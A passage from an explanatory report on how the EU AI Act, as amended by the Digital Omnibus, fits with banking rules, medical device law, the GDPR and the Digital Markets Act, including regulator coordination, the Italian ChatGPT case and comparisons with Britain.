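| AI Act duties on the model | AI Office | AI Office | AI Office |
| AI Act duties on the product | AI Office | Financial supervisor | Device authority and notified body |
| Personal data | Data protection authority | Data protection authority | Data protection authority |
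| Other law on the product | Consumer authority, and others if it needs a financial licence or has a medical purpose | Financial supervisor | Device authority and notified body |

The bank and the device maker each deal with a familiar supervisor for both the Act and their sector's law, which should limit duplication. It is clearer who supervises the consumer assistant than it is in Britain, but the Act contains no test of whether a pension suggestion is sound. If an assistant told a French customer to give up a valuable guarantee, the AI Office could check whether the provider had met its duties under the Act, but financial law would still determine whether anyone could judge the advice itself.

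A national authority that suspects such an assistant of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office can decline, but it must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, explain why. When the FCA refers a case to the CMA, the CMA can also decline, but it has no similar deadline for responding.

### What model providers owe to the companies that build on them

The Act covers every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had four main duties:

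- They must write technical documentation, including details of training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- They must give information about the model to companies that build AI systems on it.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- They must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine any of these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

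For banks and device makers, the duty to share information matters most. The provider must describe what the model can and cannot do, the tasks it is meant for, the inputs it accepts and, where applicable, the data used to develop it, and must keep this information up to date. This partly addresses the concern behind regulating models at source, which is that companies further down the chain can't find out enough on their own. But a bank would still have to test an update, because the provider could describe it accurately without knowing that the new version is worse at spotting customers in financial difficulty.

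The information goes to companies that build AI systems on the model, not to every deployer. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring tool on the model is entitled to it, but one that buys a finished tool has to rely on the maker's instructions.

For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the system's maker and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus named AI models explicitly in this duty and added fines for breaching it. A device maker could use the agreement to insist on notice of updates, while a British competitor has to negotiate for that notice without such a law. The duty will not apply until the other high-risk rules do.

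A company can also turn another company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting an office assistant to score loan applicants. The original supplier must then share its documentation and the system's known limitations, and provide access for testing. It does not have this duty if it has clearly said that customers may not make such a change. A supplier can therefore reduce its duties by describing its product narrowly, as it can under the MHRA's test of intended purpose.

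### Banking: no conflict, but some extra work

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works with national banking supervisors, compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*. The EBA thought banks might need to do some work to combine the two sets of rules.

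One reason for the lack of conflict is that the Act counts banks' compliance with existing rules towards some of its own requirements. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. A bank that follows the EU's rules on internal governance automatically satisfies most of this requirement. It still has to add procedures for managing the AI system's risks, monitoring the system in use and reporting serious incidents.

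Hogan Lovells caution that although the frameworks don't contradict each other, they may not fit together seamlessly, and a bank that satisfies its supervisor doesn't automatically comply with the Act. They also point to uncertainty over which statistical tools count as AI. If two banks use similar credit scorecards that combine traditional statistics with some automated learning, but only one bank decides that its scorecard is AI, only that bank will carry out the Act's checks. The American and British definitions of a "model" cause a similar problem across borders, but here it could arise under a single law.

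The EBA also compared the text of the two sets of rules before the high-risk duties applied. It could rule out obvious conflicts, but it could not see how supervisors would interpret the rules.

### Medical devices: one file for two laws

In June 2025, the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced joint guidance on medical AI from national device authorities and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The guidance explains that device law and the Act apply at the same time and complement each other. For example, a tumour detector needs clinical evidence under device law, and under the Act it will also need controls on its training data, logs of its operation and a design that lets clinicians oversee it.

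The main risk is that manufacturers duplicate work. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the guidance lets them add the Act's controls to their existing quality system, technical file and monitoring, as long as they fully cover both sets of requirements. A manufacturer can therefore prepare one file instead of two, which is closer to what British firms want than anything the DRCF has published.

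Only some medical devices that use AI count as high-risk under the Act. A table in Kiwa's *AIB 2025-1 MDCG 2025-6* shows that devices in class IIa and above meet the conditions, while most class I devices don't, because no notified body assesses them. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use don't meet the conditions either. A hospital could therefore build a tumour detector for its own patients without taking on the high-risk duties that a company selling the same software would have. Device law sets its own conditions for such software, but being a medical device would not make it subject to the Act's specific requirements for training data or logs.

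The two laws also use different terms for the people who use a product. Device law refers to a "user", who can be a patient checking a mole with an app at home, while the AI Act refers to a "deployer", which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A manufacturer that treated the terms as equivalent might write instructions for dermatologists but not for patients.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed the more radical step of revising device law to take over most of the Act's role for medical AI. Matching requirements would follow later. The Omnibus did not make this change, so manufacturers still have to prepare for both laws.

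### Data protection beside the AI Act

The Act leaves the GDPR almost unchanged. The Act mainly regulates product safety, while the GDPR protects a fundamental right. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) finds many overlaps between them and, in some cases, "tension and inconsistency".

For example, the Act requires a provider to publish a summary of its training data, but a provider whose summary is accurate may still have broken the GDPR when it gathered the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, addresses how the GDPR applies to scraping (the automated copying of web pages) in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Under the draft, a company that relies on its "legitimate interest" in training a model must show that the interest is lawful, that it needs the personal data and that people's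 rights don't outweigh its interest. The board suggests filtering out certain kinds of data and avoiding websites that clearly object to scraping.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because people may be able to extract some of the data from it. If the model still contains personal data, a company that deploys it, such as a bank, should check appropriately whether the provider trained it lawfully. Documents required by the AI Act might help with this check, but no AI Act authority can approve the training under the GDPR.

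Legislators settled other tensions in the Act itself. The Act requires companies to keep the logs of a high-risk system for at least six months unless data protection law requires otherwise, so a company facing two different retention periods knows which law takes priority.

The Omnibus also made it easier to check for bias. The original Act allowed makers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. A company can use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. It must also keep the sensitive data secure, not pass it to anyone else and delete it once it has corrected the bias. A British lender has to justify the same check under a condition for monitoring equality. But the EU permission doesn't oblige a deployer to look for bias,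 so the gap in British monitoring could exist in the EU too.

The EU also differs from Britain on people's right to an explanation. The GDPR covers automated decisions, and the Act adds a right to an explanation when a company bases a significant decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if an employee makes the final decision. A borrower whose loan officer nearly always follows the software's score would have this right, which closes a gap that exists in Britain. A patient whose radiologist relied on a tumour detector usually would not, because the detector is high-risk under Annex I rather than Annex III, so much the same gap remains in medicine.

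Companies are still waiting for official guidance on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* (Andrews, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, expected joint guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the Commission by early 2026. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS promised them for later that year. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year, but no draft seemed to have been published by early December.

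### The High-Level Group's map of overlaps

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits the power of the largest technology platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It also created a High-Level Group that brings together European networks of data protection, competition, consumer, telecoms and media regulators, according to the European Commission. Banking and medical device regulators are not on that list, so the group's membership has a gap similar to the DRCF's.

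In December 2025 the group endorsed the DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*. It describes overlaps well beyond the AI Act. For example, five EU laws deal with manipulative design. If an assistant hid that a company had paid for a recommendation, several authorities could object under different laws. The group wanted them to agree on what counts as a clear disclosure.

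The group also worried that companies would have to disclose too much in total. Each transparency duty may be sensible alone, but a company that followed them all separately could give customers more than they would read, so the duplication would harm the public as well as the company.

The closest thing to a conflict is over data sharing. The DMA is meant to make markets fairer by giving smaller companies more information, while the GDPR limits the use of personal data to what is necessary. Suppose a small AI company wanted records of how people use a gatekeeper's assistant to improve its own. Sharing more records would help competition but could expose more about the users. The group proposed that authorities coordinate, but didn't say which aim should prevail.

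The group also found that the laws lack consistent terms for AI and that it is unclear how far the DMA covers AI services. It recommended more work on cooperation, including in enforcement, but its paper is not binding.

In October 2025, the board and the Commission endorsed their first joint guidelines, on the DMA and the GDPR, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* (2025). The Brussels Times' *EU bodies unite to dissect overlap between competition laws, data privacy rules* (2026) reports that they have since begun work on competition and data protection law. CERRE's *DMA Regulatory Interplays* (2026), from a think tank on regulation, argues that joint guidelines should openly manage unavoidable trade-offs as well as collect each institution's position.

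### A binding procedure for data protection authorities

The EU does have a way to settle disagreements between regulators that all enforce the GDPR. A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with its lead authority, the one in the country of its main EU office. Before deciding a case, the lead authority sends a draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority, and its decision binds them all.

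An authority can also ask the board for an opinion on a general question or one that affects more than one member state (Europrivacy, 2024). If an authority refuses to follow the opinion, the board can make a binding decision. These steps are called the consistency procedure.

The ChatGPT case showed a limit of the procedure. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people, had no clear legal basis for using their data in training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after giving people more information and a way to object to the use of their data.

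OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so there was no lead authority and each country could act alone. Italy could ban the service while France allowed it. In April the board set up a task force to help national authorities share information and coordinate. The task force's May 2024 report gave common preliminary views, including that OpenAI could not use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for OpenAI's compliance.

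OpenAI had by then established an office in Ireland, which made the Irish authority its lead regulator for new matters. That authority later requested the board's December 2024 opinion on AI models. The authorities' first joint response to ChatGPT was voluntary, like the DRCF's work, but they were interpreting the same law and had a formal procedure for later questions.

The board's procedure cannot settle a dispute between a data authority and a bank supervisor. A British equivalent of the procedure would rarely be used, because the ICO is the UK's only general data protection regulator.

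### When one regulator applies another's law

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, decided in July 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether a competition authority can find that a company has broken data protection law. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had prohibited Meta from combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites without their consent. It treated the practice as an abuse of a dominant position, partly because it thought the practice broke the GDPR. Meta argued that only data protection authorities could rule on GDPR breaches.

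The court held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if this is necessary to establish an abuse. But it must first check whether a data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct, and it can't contradict such a ruling. If a data protection authority is still investigating, or the competition authority has doubts about the law, it must consult the data protection authority and may have to wait. If the data protection authority doesn't object or reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority can continue.

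This duty comes from the principle of "sincere cooperation" in the EU treaties. The DMA High-Level Group concluded more broadly from the judgment that national and EU authorities must cooperate sincerely when they enforce EU law. The same reasoning could apply if a financial supervisor had to interpret the GDPR in a case about a refused loan, but the court did not decide that question.

The ruling prevents contradictory interpretations of one law, but different laws can still impose different requirements. If the FCA and the ICO disagreed about what to tell customers with frozen accounts, a similar British rule would stop the FCA from contradicting the ICO's decisions on data protection, but the FCA could still set stricter requirements under financial law. The ruling doesn't bind British courts because it came after the UK left the EU.

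### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The rules for systems in Annex III, such as credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for systems in Annex I, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. For now, European lenders and device makers work mainly under laws that predate the Act.

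Several other changes aim to reduce duplication:

- By August 2027 the Commission must specify where makers of medical devices and some other products can skip particular duties under the Act because their sector's law already gives equal protection.
- By the same month it must publish guidance on combining the Act's risk and quality procedures with those that product law already requires.
- A lender that has to assess how its credit-scoring system affects people's fundamental rights can reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment.
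- Where device law provides a combined procedure, a notified body can apply once for authority to assess products under both laws.

The Omnibus also adopted a sector-based approach for one industry, machinery, by moving it out of the Act's full system of high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) concludes that companies have more time but not materially less work. How much duplication disappears depends largely on rules the Commission has yet to write. The EDPB and the EDPS supported simpler administration in their opinion on the proposal, but warned that it must not weaken fundamental rights.

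The delay also creates a difference between companies based on when they launch their systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A bank that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 can keep using it without meeting the new duties, while a competitor that launches an identical one a month later may have to meet them from the start. The first bank would also have a reason to put off significant improvements to its system.
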